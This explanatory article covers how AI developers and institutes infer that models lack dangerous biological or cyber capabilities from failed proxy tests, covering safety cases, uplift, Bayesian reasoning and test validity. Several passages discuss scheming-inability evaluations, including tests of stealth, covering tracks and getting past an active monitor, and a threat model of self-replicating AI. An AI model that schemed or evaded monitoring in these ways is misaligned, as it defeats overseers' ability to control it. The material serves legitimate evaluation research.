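# Inferring that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability from poor results on proxy evaluations

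## What is a proxy evaluation, and why not test the real harm?

A proxy evaluation tests an AI model on a safe task to learn about a dangerous one. AI companies and government institutes run such tests on large general-purpose models, mainly to judge whether a model could seriously help someone who wants to carry out a biological attack or break into critical computer systems. If the model does badly on the safe task, the evaluators may conclude that it could not do the dangerous one either. Whether that conclusion is justified depends a great deal on which safe task they chose.

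To test directly whether a model could help a novice produce a dangerous virus, evaluators would recruit a few hundred people with little training, give all of them a laboratory and half of them the model, and count how many in each group produced the virus. Nobody can run this experiment, because treaties and criminal law forbid making biological weapons and each success would create a new hazard. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns more generally that imitating attackers realistically in misuse testing may be "prohibitively dangerous or unethical". Evaluators may also be unable to match the time, facilities and specialist knowledge that a real attacker could have.

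Using a harmless virus removes the danger, but the study still takes a lot of time and money. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that large studies with human participants can take months to plan, run and analyse, while AI models advance from week to week. A developer that waited for such a study before every release would release very few models, and few people might still use the tested model by the time the study was finished. *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, an essay from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, estimates that a laboratory study with enough participants costs millions of dollars. Developing a set of test questions costs tens to hundreds of thousands, and running it again on the next model costs a fraction of that.

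Grading is also hard. A computer can mark a multiple-choice answer instantly, but experts can only offer an opinion on whether a written laboratory protocol would work until somebody carries it out. Describing its own laboratory work with the model GPT-5, OpenAI contrasted biology with mathematics, where people can check an idea rigorously without a physical experiment. Most advances in biology need the experiment. No acceptable experiment can test the final step, whether the virus would spread and kill.

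Finally, a realistic test is difficult to publish. NIST advises care before sharing detailed attack scenarios, information about specific pathogens, or the steps for making and delivering an agent. According to SecureBio, the more closely a test matches a particular threat, the stronger the case for keeping it private, but a private test gets less outside scrutiny. Developers can reduce this problem by sharing the test with a few trusted auditors, though most readers of a safety report still have to take the most relevant results on trust.

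These obstacles are lower for computer attacks. With the owner's permission, evaluators can let a model attack a real system, which is about as close to the harmful act as a legal test can come. But nobody will let a model attack a working power grid, so evaluators still need proxies for the most serious attacks.

### The terms

A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do, rather than what it tends to do. A model that could write a working attack program but refuses almost every request for one still has the capability, and a user who gets around the refusals can use it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, therefore requires evaluators to use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses on safety grounds.

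A *threat model*, which some authors call a "risk model", describes who would cause which harm, to what target and by what steps. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a technical non-expert who uses an AI system to help find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The *threat task* is the harmful task whose feasibility is in question. A *proxy task* is one that evaluators can run safely and treat as evidence about the threat task. In the virus example, the threat task is producing the pathogen. Proxy tasks might include answering questions about why a cell culture has failed, or growing a harmless virus that requires similar techniques.

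Threat tasks usually involve a sequence of steps. OpenAI divides the creation of a biological threat into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. A model may help a lot with one stage and not at all with another. NIST adds that physical infrastructure, distribution and controls on materials may affect the actual risk more than anything a model contributes.

*Uplift* is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with other resources, usually the internet. Vaccaro and colleagues propose to express it as a ratio,

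U = HAI / H,

where HAI is the performance of people who have the model and H the performance of people who do not. A value of 1 means that the model made no difference, and a value of 5 means that people did five times as well. If nobody succeeds without the model and somebody succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite; Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a warning flag of its own, because the model has made a harmful act possible for people who were previously incapable of it. The ratio does conceal the starting point. A rise from 1 to 5 percent and a rise from 10 to 50 percent both give a value of 5, and they are very different findings about danger.

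A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which excludes complete beginners. A model might reach Critical if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models that reach High, and during development as well for those that reach Critical.

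An *inability claim* is the claim that a model could not do the threat task, or enable someone to do it, even with no safeguards in place. A developer making a control claim instead concedes that the model might be dangerous without safeguards, but argues that filters, monitoring or restricted access prevent the harm. Goemans and colleagues chose inability for their template because they consider it the simplest and best understood safety argument.

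Developers can state an inability claim in a single sentence or make it part of a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Engineers have long used safety cases, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces their formal history to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists four components: a scope (which system, released to whom), objectives that define "safe enough", arguments that the system meets them, and the evidence for those arguments. Reviewers are to assume that the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise.

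Buhl and colleagues give an example of a numerical objective, in which risk becomes unacceptable at a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. Goemans and colleagues decline to use a number. They argue that nobody can yet convert a score on a set of hacking exercises into such a probability, and that giving one would suggest a rigour the method lacks. Proxy evaluations therefore tend to end in a judgement that the risk is acceptable, without an estimate of its size.

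### The main kinds of proxy

Evaluators have a range of tests, and more realistic tests generally cost more. The tests below are only loosely ordered, because some are from computer security and others are from biology.

Multiple-choice knowledge questions are the easiest proxy evaluations to run. The evaluator counts correct answers, often over hundreds or thousands of questions. One such set is WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* compares 27 models on eight biology benchmarks, drawn from sources that include WMDP. The score doesn't show whether the model can produce the same information without a list of answers to choose from, or whether a novice would know what to ask. It also doesn't measure any of the hands-on work people would have to do.

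In a capture-the-flag challenge, a standard exercise in security training, somebody hides a string of text (the flag) in a test system and the model tries to retrieve it. A program can score the result because the model either finds the flag or fails. The designer makes sure that a way in exists, but an attacker can't be sure of that with a real target. The exercise also leaves out much of a real attack, such as choosing the victim, staying unnoticed and using the access to do damage.

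An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that let it act over many steps. Evaluators can give an agent a single subtask from a longer operation and score whether the result is correct. NIST's examples include finding and fixing a simple flaw in malicious software. Such a test doesn't show whether the agent can link the steps of an operation together, because the evaluator has already decided that this step is needed, supplied the right inputs, and removed any errors that earlier steps would have left.

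A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which an agent can attempt a whole attack, for example from a first foothold on one machine to control of a server several machines away. It therefore tests whether the agent can link the steps together, which tests of single steps do not. Evaluators record how many steps the agent completes. Ranges usually leave out the organisation around a real network, including its security staff, its partly documented old equipment and the employees who might notice that something is wrong.

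All of these tests score the model by itself, yet in many threat models a human carries out the harm with the model's help. Human uplift studies on text tasks measure how much the model helps people. Researchers give one group of participants the model and another group only ordinary resources, ask both for written work such as a plan or a protocol, and have experts grade it. Vaccaro and colleagues want a third arm in which the model works alone, so that researchers can tell real collaboration from a participant merely passing on the model's output. A text study can cover every stage from idea to release without any laboratory work. However, it does not show whether participants could execute what they wrote, and laboratory work depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and find hard to write down.

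Hands-on laboratory trials with harmless materials come closest to the virus question. Participants carry out real procedures, with or without the model's advice, and researchers score physical results, such as whether the cells grew or the assembly worked. But the trials leave out an attacker's other problems, which include obtaining restricted materials, avoiding detection and delivering the agent. The volunteers also work to a timetable and without malice. SecureBio warns that a study may appear to show no risk when its design could not have detected any, because it had too few participants or because the control group got AI help through everyday software.

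A proxy's realism in this sense is separate from its relationship to the threat task. NIST distinguishes tests that nearly match the threat task, safe variants that demand the same capabilities, single steps of the threat task, tasks that call for similar skills, and tasks that are easier. A cheap question set can be useful evidence if experts are confident that it is much easier than the threat task. Even an expensive laboratory trial can mislead if it tests the wrong skill.

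### Who relies on the inference

Developers use proxy results to decide whether they can release a model and with what safeguards. Before a release, for example, OpenAI staff run automated tests that the company describes as measuring proxies for a capability threshold. Each test has a preset score that would indicate the model may have crossed that threshold. If the results stay below those scores, the Safety Advisory Group, a body of company leaders, may conclude that the model lacks High or Critical capability and recommend no further action. It can also ask for a "deep dive", meaning slower and more expensive work such as expert probing or laboratory studies. This procedure is part of an April 2025 policy, which OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) still called the foundation of the company's approach to the most serious risks.

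Government institutes depend on the same inference when they test models or advise those who do. The British AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, which accompanied the work by Goemans and colleagues, describes inability as the implicit argument "whenever we use capability evaluations to show that a system is safe". The institute's staff also expect the argument to weaken as scores approach the thresholds, since small doubts about the tests then matter more. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could also review a developer's safety case to decide whether the developer has met a legal duty to manage risk.

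The case that the first generations of these models were safe rested mainly on their inability to cause serious harm. Goemans and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers largely relied on this argument, openly or tacitly. OpenAI said in April 2025 that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to rely on inability too, but predicted that the argument would stop working as models improved. Several models have reached capability thresholds in 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, it cited preliminary evidence that Astra might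 meet that threshold.

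## When does failing a proxy show that a model cannot do the real thing?

To get from a failed proxy to an inability claim, evaluators need two premises:

- Any model that can do the threat task, or enable someone to do it, can pass the proxy task.
- This model cannot pass the proxy task.

If both are true, the model cannot do the threat task or enable anyone to do it. The argument is valid, so any doubt must be about the premises. Evaluators can run the test to find out whether the model passes, but the argument assumes that they gave the model the best prompts, tools and extra training that an attacker could give it. They also need to run the test enough times to know that a score below the pass mark is not due to chance. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), of which only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates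 or statistical tests when comparing results.

The necessity premise, that any model able to do the threat task would pass the proxy, is much harder to check because evaluators usually have no such model to examine. A proxy score can't support the premise either, because it only describes the model that took the test.

Someone who cannot swim one length of a pool cannot swim the English Channel, because the crossing takes much more of the same ability. Being unable to swim butterfly doesn't rule out the crossing, since the swimmer could use front crawl. Yet results on both pool tests would probably correlate with success in the Channel. Goemans and colleagues define proxy tasks as tasks on which performance correlates with the broader capability, but they say their safety argument also requires that failure on the proxy imply that the threat model is of no concern.

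We can often guess which tasks a person will find easier. A student who can solve differential equations, for example, can almost certainly do long division. AI models are less predictable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, describes their capabilities as "jagged", meaning that they may do well on a hard task and badly on one that looks easier. It adds that results depend heavily on the examples and prompts used, which makes it difficult to show with high confidence that a system cannot do a dangerous task.

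A model that cannot complete an attack alone may still supply the one thing a human attacker lacks. If the proxy tests the model alone, evaluators need a further reason to think that a human working with the model would also fail.

Even a plausible version of the premise can be false. In 2025 Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend). It argued partly that severe harm would require the stealth of the most skilled humans, since ordinary oversight stops less skilled employees from doing serious damage. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by six outside reviewers, gives counterexamples to this claim. In the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more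 in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after deploying faulty code.

Both were accidents, and Knight Capital lost less than the $1 billion that the reviewers chose as one mark of severe harm. But the CrowdStrike accident alone shows that people under ordinary oversight can do enormous damage without hiding anything. A model could therefore fail every test of stealth and still be dangerous if it had access to the right system.

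### The standard structure

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, spell out what else a developer has to show. Their standard inability argument has six claims, several of which involve a red team, a group of people who play the part of the attacker:

1. The red team has identified strategies that users or the AI system could follow to cause unacceptable harm if nothing restricted them.
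2. The red team has designed proxy tasks such that a system unable to do them is unable to carry out those strategies.
3. The system cannot do the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which is further training aimed at those tasks.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out the ability to do the proxy tasks.
5. The system will remain unable to do them throughout its deployment, even as it learns or as people modify it.
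6. The red team is good enough at finding harmful strategies, compared with real users and with the AI system itself.

The necessity premise is the claim about how the red team designed the proxy tasks. The claims about fine-tuning support the test result. The other claims are needed because a proxy designed for one strategy may be irrelevant to another, and because a result from the day of release can go out of date. Clymer and colleagues accept that red teams will inevitably miss some strategies. They suggest that developers compensate with a margin of safety, for instance by showing that the system fails even much easier versions of the task.

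In one of their examples, the feared outcome is an AI system that earns money on the internet, copies itself and accumulates resources, and the proxy is using a web browser to open an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Opening the account isn't a necessary step, because a system could earn money in some other way. The proxy may still be a good one, but the case for it depends on the judgement that a system able to run a profitable business online could almost certainly fill in a sign-up form.

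### A template for cyber attacks

Goemans and colleagues develop this kind of argument in more detail for cyberattacks. Their template starts with the claim that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk and ends with the test scores meant to support it.

Goemans and colleagues first separate conventional attacks, which use techniques that defenders already understand, from novel ones. Nobody can write a proxy for an attack that nobody has thought of, so proxy results are evidence only about conventional attacks. For novel attacks, their template relies instead on monitoring after release and a plan to take the system offline. They acknowledge that harm could occur before monitoring detects it, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

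For these, the developer lists threat models and tests at least the "easiest", meaning those that need the least sophisticated capabilities. Goemans and colleagues argue that a system that cannot enable even these is unlikely to be a serious concern under the other threat models. This applies the necessity premise to whole threat models, and it is open to the same doubt. Guiding a novice through an entire attack may take broader ability than helping an expert with one difficult step, so a model could fail to enable the "easiest" threat model and still be useful to the expert.

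The technical non-expert in their infrastructure example might be a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The risk is that the AI system would raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, someone with one to three years of professional experience. Uplift in this template means moving an attacker up a whole tier of skill, so a system that let the same novice attack ten times as many targets would produce no uplift. Goemans and colleagues say that future work should also account for the scale and frequency of attacks.

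Next, the developer chooses proxy tasks. The template uses two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one for discovering weaknesses and one for exploiting them. The discovery challenges range from finding a known flaw from a short description to finding complex new flaws that existing tools would miss. The developer sets a pass mark by estimating how well an apprentice would do with only internet search, ideally by testing people on the same challenges.

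The developer then decides how to run the challenges. The AI system can work alone, work with hints and corrections from a person, or advise a person who does the work. Goemans and colleagues want both automated tests and studies with people, because an attacker with technical skills could build an agent that does better than a person who only chats with the model. The final result might be that the system, with human oversight, did not beat the apprentice's score on the discovery challenges. The template also requires evidence that the evaluators made no serious errors.

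Two kinds of step connect the broad safety claim to that result. *Decomposition* breaks a claim into parts, as when the developer makes a separate claim for each threat model. It works if the parts cover everything important. *Substitution* replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar. For example, the claim that the system is bad at finding weaknesses becomes the claim that it did badly on a particular set of challenges. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, describe this step as converting "something measured" into "something useful". Substitution works only if the challenges and test conditions represent the real task well enough, and the developer has to support that with experiments or expert opinion.

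Goemans and colleagues list two defeaters for this part of the argument. One, D5.1, is that evaluators may choose tasks that the system does badly on, perhaps under commercial pressure to release it. This can happen without dishonesty. Suppose a developer drafts a hundred challenges, finds that the model solves thirty, and drops those as too easy to be informative. The model now scores zero on the remaining seventy, but only because the developer removed every challenge it had solved. Having outsiders check the selection would help.

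The other defeater, D5.2, is that skills interact, so the combined scores may not capture everything the system can do. For example, a model that is poor at discovering weaknesses but good at exploiting them might have an unremarkable average score. An attacker who took known weaknesses from a public list would need only its skill at exploitation.

Barrett and colleagues tried to estimate how likely these objections are to hold. They had 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, play different experts and revise their forecasts over several rounds. The panel put D5.1 at 66 percent and D5.2 at 68 percent. These figures deserve little weight, since every panellist was the same model and the panel gave seven of the eight defeaters it considered between 62 and 73 percent.

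Their arithmetic about long arguments is more useful. One fragment of the cyber argument has just seven components. If the components are independent and all of them have to be true, reaching 95 percent confidence overall requires about 99.3 percent confidence in each. With 95 percent confidence in each, overall confidence would be about 70 percent.

### How much a failed test proves

Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false, and suggest that later work could attach probabilities. For a failed proxy, Bayes' rule gives

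P(capable | fail) = P(capable) × P(fail | capable) / P(fail).

P(capable) is the probability, before the test, that the model can do the threat task. P(fail | capable) is the probability that a capable model would fail the proxy. P(fail) is the overall probability of failing the proxy, which also depends on how often incapable models fail.

Suppose evaluators think there is a 20 percent chance that a new model is capable. They can use an easy proxy or a hard one, with the following invented failure rates:

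| | Easy proxy | Hard proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Capable models that fail | 5% | 50% |
| Incapable models that fail | 40% | 95% |
| Probability that the model is capable, after a fail | 3% | 12% |
| Probability that the model is capable, after a pass | 28% | 71% |

Of 1,000 such models, 200 would be capable. On the easy proxy, 10 of the capable models and 320 of the others would fail, so capable models would make up 3 percent of the 330 failures. On the hard proxy, 100 of the capable models and 760 of the others would fail, so capable models would make up 12 percent of the 860 failures.

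A developer that used only the hard proxy could report 88 percent confidence that its model was incapable, but that confidence was already 80 percent before the test. Barrett and colleagues discuss several ways to measure evidence by how much it changes a probability. The simplest is to subtract the old probability from the new one. By this measure, failing the easy proxy raises confidence by 17 percentage points, and failing the hard proxy raises it by 8.

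Evaluators can estimate how often incapable models fail a proxy by testing older and weaker models, which are plentiful. They rarely know how often capable models fail it. To measure that directly, they would need several models that can do the threat task, and for the worst threat tasks nobody can safely find out which models can. Evaluators can test human experts instead, but experts may fail the proxy for different reasons than models do.

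This missing number can change the conclusion. If 20 percent of capable models failed the easy proxy instead of 5 percent, a model that failed would still have an 11 percent chance of being capable. If 40 percent failed, failing would not be evidence of inability, because capable and incapable models would fail equally often. For a developer to be 99.9 percent sure of inability after this one test, fewer than about one in 600 capable models could fail it. To confirm a rate that low, the developer would have to test well over a thousand capable models.

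The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case applied the same reasoning to real test results. For each claim, they asked whether the results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They decided not to assign probabilities because these would have been highly subjective, the tests overlapped, and the main disagreements were about what the tests measured and whether the results would carry over to real use.

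One assessment of Gemini 2.5 Pro's results found moderate support for the claim that the model did not reliably show top human-level stealth on Google's own tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked such stealth in deployment. The most informative failures came from tasks where the model had to cover its tracks or get past an active monitoring system, because a very stealthy model should have done noticeably better. A long task that involved strategic rule-breaking was less informative, since a stealthy model with poor planning skills would also fail it.

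Another weakness was that nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in, required the model to realise that it could only finish the task by changing a configuration file. The reviewers therefore refused to count the tests as eleven independent pieces of evidence. The two who weighed the evidence valued the exercise for making them examine the tests from several angles, though they did not find its outputs directly useful.

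### Ruling out and ruling in

The example also shows why one test can rarely both rule a capability out and rule it in. Passing the easy proxy raises the probability of capability only from 20 to 28 percent, because 60 percent of incapable models pass it too. Passing the hard one raises it to 71 percent. A good *rule-out test* is one that nearly all capable models pass, so that a failure is strong evidence of inability, while a good *rule-in test* is one that nearly all incapable models fail, so that a pass is strong evidence of danger. One test could serve both purposes only if it separated the two groups almost perfectly.

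A 2024 essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence argued that a model that failed existing biology tests was probably safe, but that passing them did not clearly show a model was dangerous. The British AI Security Institute had written biology questions that were hard to answer with a search engine. Leading models did about as well as PhD students who had an hour per question and could look things up, but sceptics could reply that knowing facts is different from getting an experiment to work. The models of the time did much worse than PhD researchers on a later test of working out why a laboratory protocol had failed. The essay treats that result as reassuring, but notes that the researchers could use tools and the models could not. A capable model might therefore have failed because it could not search the web.

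According to the essay, when a model passes a test, companies make a harder one, and they may never arrive at a test that would justify expensive precautions if a model passed it. The arithmetic above suggests that harder tests also make failure less reassuring, because more capable models fail them. A company that replaces its easy test with a hard one may keep reporting failures as evidence of safety long after they have stopped being good evidence.

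The essay suggests designing a convincing rule-in test first and working backwards. In its hypothetical trial, non-experts each get $50,000, a secure laboratory set up like a garage, and perhaps three months to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half have AI mentors, while the rest have only the internet. They have to choose a protocol, buy the equipment and get past suppliers' customer checks themselves. If many more people succeeded with AI mentors than without, it would be hard to deny that the model was dangerous. If nobody succeeded, the result would be less conclusive, since a real group might have more time or include somebody with laboratory training.

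Until such a test exists, a developer whose model passes the easy proxies cannot claim that the model lacks the capability or show that it is dangerous. OpenAI was in roughly this position with Astra in early August 2026.

### What validity means for a dangerous capability

Psychologists have long used test scores to infer things they cannot observe, such as personality traits. They call such a thing a construct, and a test has *construct validity* if its scores reflect it. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, complains that AI researchers often report benchmark scores as though they were capabilities. A model may score too high because it saw the questions during training, and mistakes in the answer key may make its score misleading.

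The effect of an evaluation error on an inability claim depends on whether the error raises or lowers scores. If a model saw the questions in advance and still failed, the failure is more convincing evidence of inability. If the answer key is wrong, a capable model may fail, and the developer may then release a dangerous model.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes two threats to construct validity. A test may cover only part of the ability, or something irrelevant may affect the score, as when AI-assisted writing gets better marks because it is fluent. Claims that a model lacks an ability are more vulnerable to irrelevant factors that lower its score than to those that raise it. For example, a model could be well aware of its situation and still fail Google DeepMind's tests of situational awareness because it gave up too early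 or used its tools badly.

*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes a study in which agents that did nothing passed 38 percent of a set of airline booking tasks. A flaw like that makes a pass weaker evidence of capability, but it doesn't by itself cause capable models to fail.

A test has *content validity* if it samples the whole capability rather than only the parts that are easy to measure. Public benchmarks cover some dangerous capabilities badly. Caban cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions in which none dealt with evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. A low score on those benchmarks would be little evidence that a model lacks any of these capabilities.

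A rule-out test does not have to cover every step of the threat task. If the model cannot do one unavoidable step, and neither the attacker nor another tool can do it instead, the other steps make no difference. But evaluators do need to cover every route to the harm, because a model that cannot discover new software flaws may still help an attacker who uses known ones. For a rule-in test, one complete route is enough to show danger, but the test has to include all the difficult steps along it.

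*Predictive validity* is the extent to which a score predicts a later result outside the test. A university can compare entrance exam scores with degree results, but for a biological attack there is no acceptable result to compare with. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of evidence that AI systems might escape human control, leaves out criterion validity, the broader category that includes predictive validity, because the capabilities it covers have no established "gold-standard" measure.

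Evaluators can still check whether one test predicts another. Kearns built a statistical model that separates a language model's size from its capabilities and allows for measurement error. It predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting more accurately than an earlier method that also estimated capabilities from benchmark scores but ignored measurement error. This is useful evidence that the scores reflect something general, but it cannot show how any of the benchmarks relate to a real attack, because scores on a whole set of tests could predict one another even if every test omitted the same practical obstacle.

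*Ecological validity* is the similarity between test conditions and real ones. Goemans and colleagues worry that volunteers may lack the motivation of real attackers and work under different practical constraints. An unrealistic test can still support an inability claim if it is easier than the real task. For example, a simulated network without security staff is easier to attack than a real one, so a model that cannot break into it is unlikely to do better against active defenders. But a volunteer who gives up after an afternoon makes the real task look harder than it is for an attacker who can keep trying for weeks.

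## How can a proxy be made easier than the threat task?

A proxy task is strictly easier than the threat task if every way of doing the threat task requires the skill that the proxy tests, and the proxy requires no more of that skill than the threat task does. In that case, a model that cannot do the proxy cannot do the threat task either.

If the threat task is to swim the Channel, swimming one length of a pool meets both conditions. If the task is only to reach France, the swimmer can take a ferry, so failing the pool test doesn't show that they can't get there. Failing also proves little if the swimmer had to wear a winter coat in the pool, because one length in a coat may be harder than a much longer swim without it. Shortening the pool would help the swimmer in the coat, but a swimmer who failed could still take the ferry, so a designer has to check the two conditions separately.

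### Removing difficulty

The designer first has to decide which skill to test. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, start from the decision that the test will inform and work towards the capability that would make a critical difference to an attacker. In their running example, the decision is whether to allow the release of an AI system that might help software developers attack the critical site where they work, such as a power plant. These developers can already program and know the site, so testing the system on either would be of little use. They lack the ability to get from one computer on the network to others while running malicious code, which security specialists call lateral movement. A test of lateral movement alone leaves out the rest of the attack.

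Dropping steps can make a test much easier because each step is another chance to fail. If a model completes each step of a ten-step attack 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, it completes the whole attack about 11 percent of the time.

Evaluators can also supply things that an attacker would have to obtain, such as tools, login details or a laboratory. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) warn that a laboratory study may overestimate uplift if it provides infrastructure that somebody starting from scratch would struggle to get. This bias is useful in a rule-out test, because if volunteers with a model and a good laboratory fail, similar people with the same model and no laboratory are unlikely to succeed.

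Cybersecurity proxies often leave out the defenders. The British AI Security Institute (AISI) builds its cyber ranges as small, undefended networks and starts the model inside them (AISI, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, 2026). An evaluator can also give hints, such as the name of the file that contains the flaw.

Allowing more attempts also makes a proxy easier. A model that succeeds once in twenty tries will usually fail a test that allows only one, but it has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once if allowed fifty.

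Finally, evaluators can give credit for partial answers. Gekker and colleagues point out that under pass-or-fail scoring, a model that gets 90 percent of a procedure right but fails the last step scores zero. A human attacker might be able to complete the procedure. They recommend scoring whole tasks when the concern is an AI system acting alone, and subtasks when it is a person who needs help with particular steps.

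### Difficulty that nobody intended

Practical choices about how to run a test can add obstacles that real attackers never face. Limits on time or computation are common examples. AISI caps models at 2.5 million tokens (small chunks of text) per task on its suite of self-contained hacking tasks so that it can compare results over time, but it acknowledges that the cap understates what the models can do. The suite contains six tasks that should take a human expert more than eight hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap.

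Human participants also need time. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that volunteers may spend the start of a study learning the test environment. If the study ends soon afterwards, it may underestimate real attackers, who can keep working at full speed.

A test may also withhold tools. Some evaluators run hacking tests without internet access for safety reasons, but real attackers can usually go online. Goemans and colleagues add that a government might train a model on a private database of software weaknesses that the evaluators don't have. They suggest setting cautious pass marks to allow for this.

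Sometimes a purely technical obstacle lowers a model's score. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on more than 1,900 biology research tasks. GPT-5.2 Pro's scores were artificially low on tasks that supplied DNA sequences as files, because the interface the researchers used to access the model did not accept the right file types.

An apparent simplification, such as pasting a DNA sequence into the question instead of making the model open a file, can make a task harder. On tasks about designing a DNA cloning procedure, two models with access to tools appeared to do better with the file. Laurent and colleagues think this was probably because the sequences were so long, often 3,000 base pairs or more.

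Trick questions are another source of difficulty. Gekker and colleagues suggest using misleading variable names to make a test harder on purpose. If the names refer to unrelated encryption standards, a model may do much worse at finding the flaw in the code. This may be useful in a test meant to be demanding, but in a rule-out test it could cause a model to fail even if it would have no trouble with ordinary code.

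Realism can add difficulty too. LABBench2 contains more realistic versions of the tasks in the earlier LAB-Bench, and models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower on the new versions. Laurent and colleagues attribute the drop to features such as open-ended answers and having to find the right paper or read the data from a file. These changes make sense for measuring how well a model does research, but they are less helpful for showing that a model lacks a capability, because a person could find the paper and give it to the model.

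The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 50 capture-the-flag challenges in which the model works alone until it finds the flag or has used 1,000 commands. It argues that this autonomy and "end-to-end difficulty" make the challenges a meaningful proxy for uplift in cyberattacks. The difficulty makes a pass more worrying, which is useful in a test meant to show that a model has a dangerous capability. But uplift involves a person, who might notice after 200 commands that the model was on the wrong track and redirect it.

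To catch such problems, Goemans and colleagues want evaluators to keep improving the prompts, tools and training on a set of practice tasks until they no longer see spurious failures. They also want independent reviewers to read the records of individual attempts. Gekker and colleagues recommend overlapping tests, since any one test may depend on a hidden assumption about how a model will approach the problem. A capable model might fail one test by accident but is less likely to fail several that depend on different assumptions.

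### The case of ProtocolQA

It can be difficult to tell whether a proxy is easier than the threat task, as with ProtocolQA, one part of LAB-Bench. The question writers change or leave out a step in a published laboratory protocol and describe what goes wrong in the experiment. The model then has to say which step to correct. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) still includes ProtocolQA among its evidence on a model's biological capabilities.

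One proxy is to have the model find a mistake planted in a page of instructions, which sounds easier than making a dangerous virus. Ho and Berg object that it is unclear how well planted errors reflect real ones, and that somebody who wants to use a public protocol can read the correct version.

The more serious problem for an inability claim is that an attacker can look up the correct protocol and so avoid having to spot altered instructions. Experiments can still go wrong when the protocol is right, for example because cells become contaminated or somebody stores a reagent at the wrong temperature. Anyone trying to make a virus may well have to solve problems like these. A model could be poor at spotting altered instructions but good at helping a person work out what they did wrong while following sound ones.

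Ho and Berg nevertheless consider poor scores on biology benchmarks a good sign that a model adds minimal risk. This inference relies on correlation, and is reasonable if a model that misses an obviously wrong incubation temperature is probably bad at laboratory work in general.

It is also hard to say whether the questions need more troubleshooting skill than a real laboratory does. In some respects they need less, since a new version of the test, ProtocolQA2, tells the model what went wrong, and experts choose errors that would definitely spoil the experiment. But it also asks the model to name only one error, because models tend to suggest several changes. A person in a laboratory could try all of those changes, so a model that would have put the right answer third on its list could be quite useful to that person and still get no marks.

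Newer tests address parts of the objection. *LabCompiler* (2026) uses planted errors alongside errors that experts found in protocols written by teams in iGEM, a synthetic biology competition. This makes the mistakes more natural, though an attacker may still start with a correct protocol. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) gives the model a published protocol and a scientist's request to extend or modify it. The model can use tools and answers in its own words. The benchmark's 149 tasks are closer to the help somebody with a correct protocol might want, but a person with the same equipment as the original laboratory might not need to change the protocol.

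### Routes around the tested skill

Many cyber tests measure how well a model finds or exploits software flaws, but a model could fail all of them and still help with an attack that doesn't rely on such flaws. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, an attacker used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 FortiGate network firewalls in over 55 countries. The Amazon Web Services post *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* attributes the campaign to an unsophisticated, Russian-speaking actor who wanted money. Amazon's investigators saw no exploitation of flaws in the firewalls. The attacker got in through exposed management ports and weak passwords, on devices that didn't require a second proof of identity.

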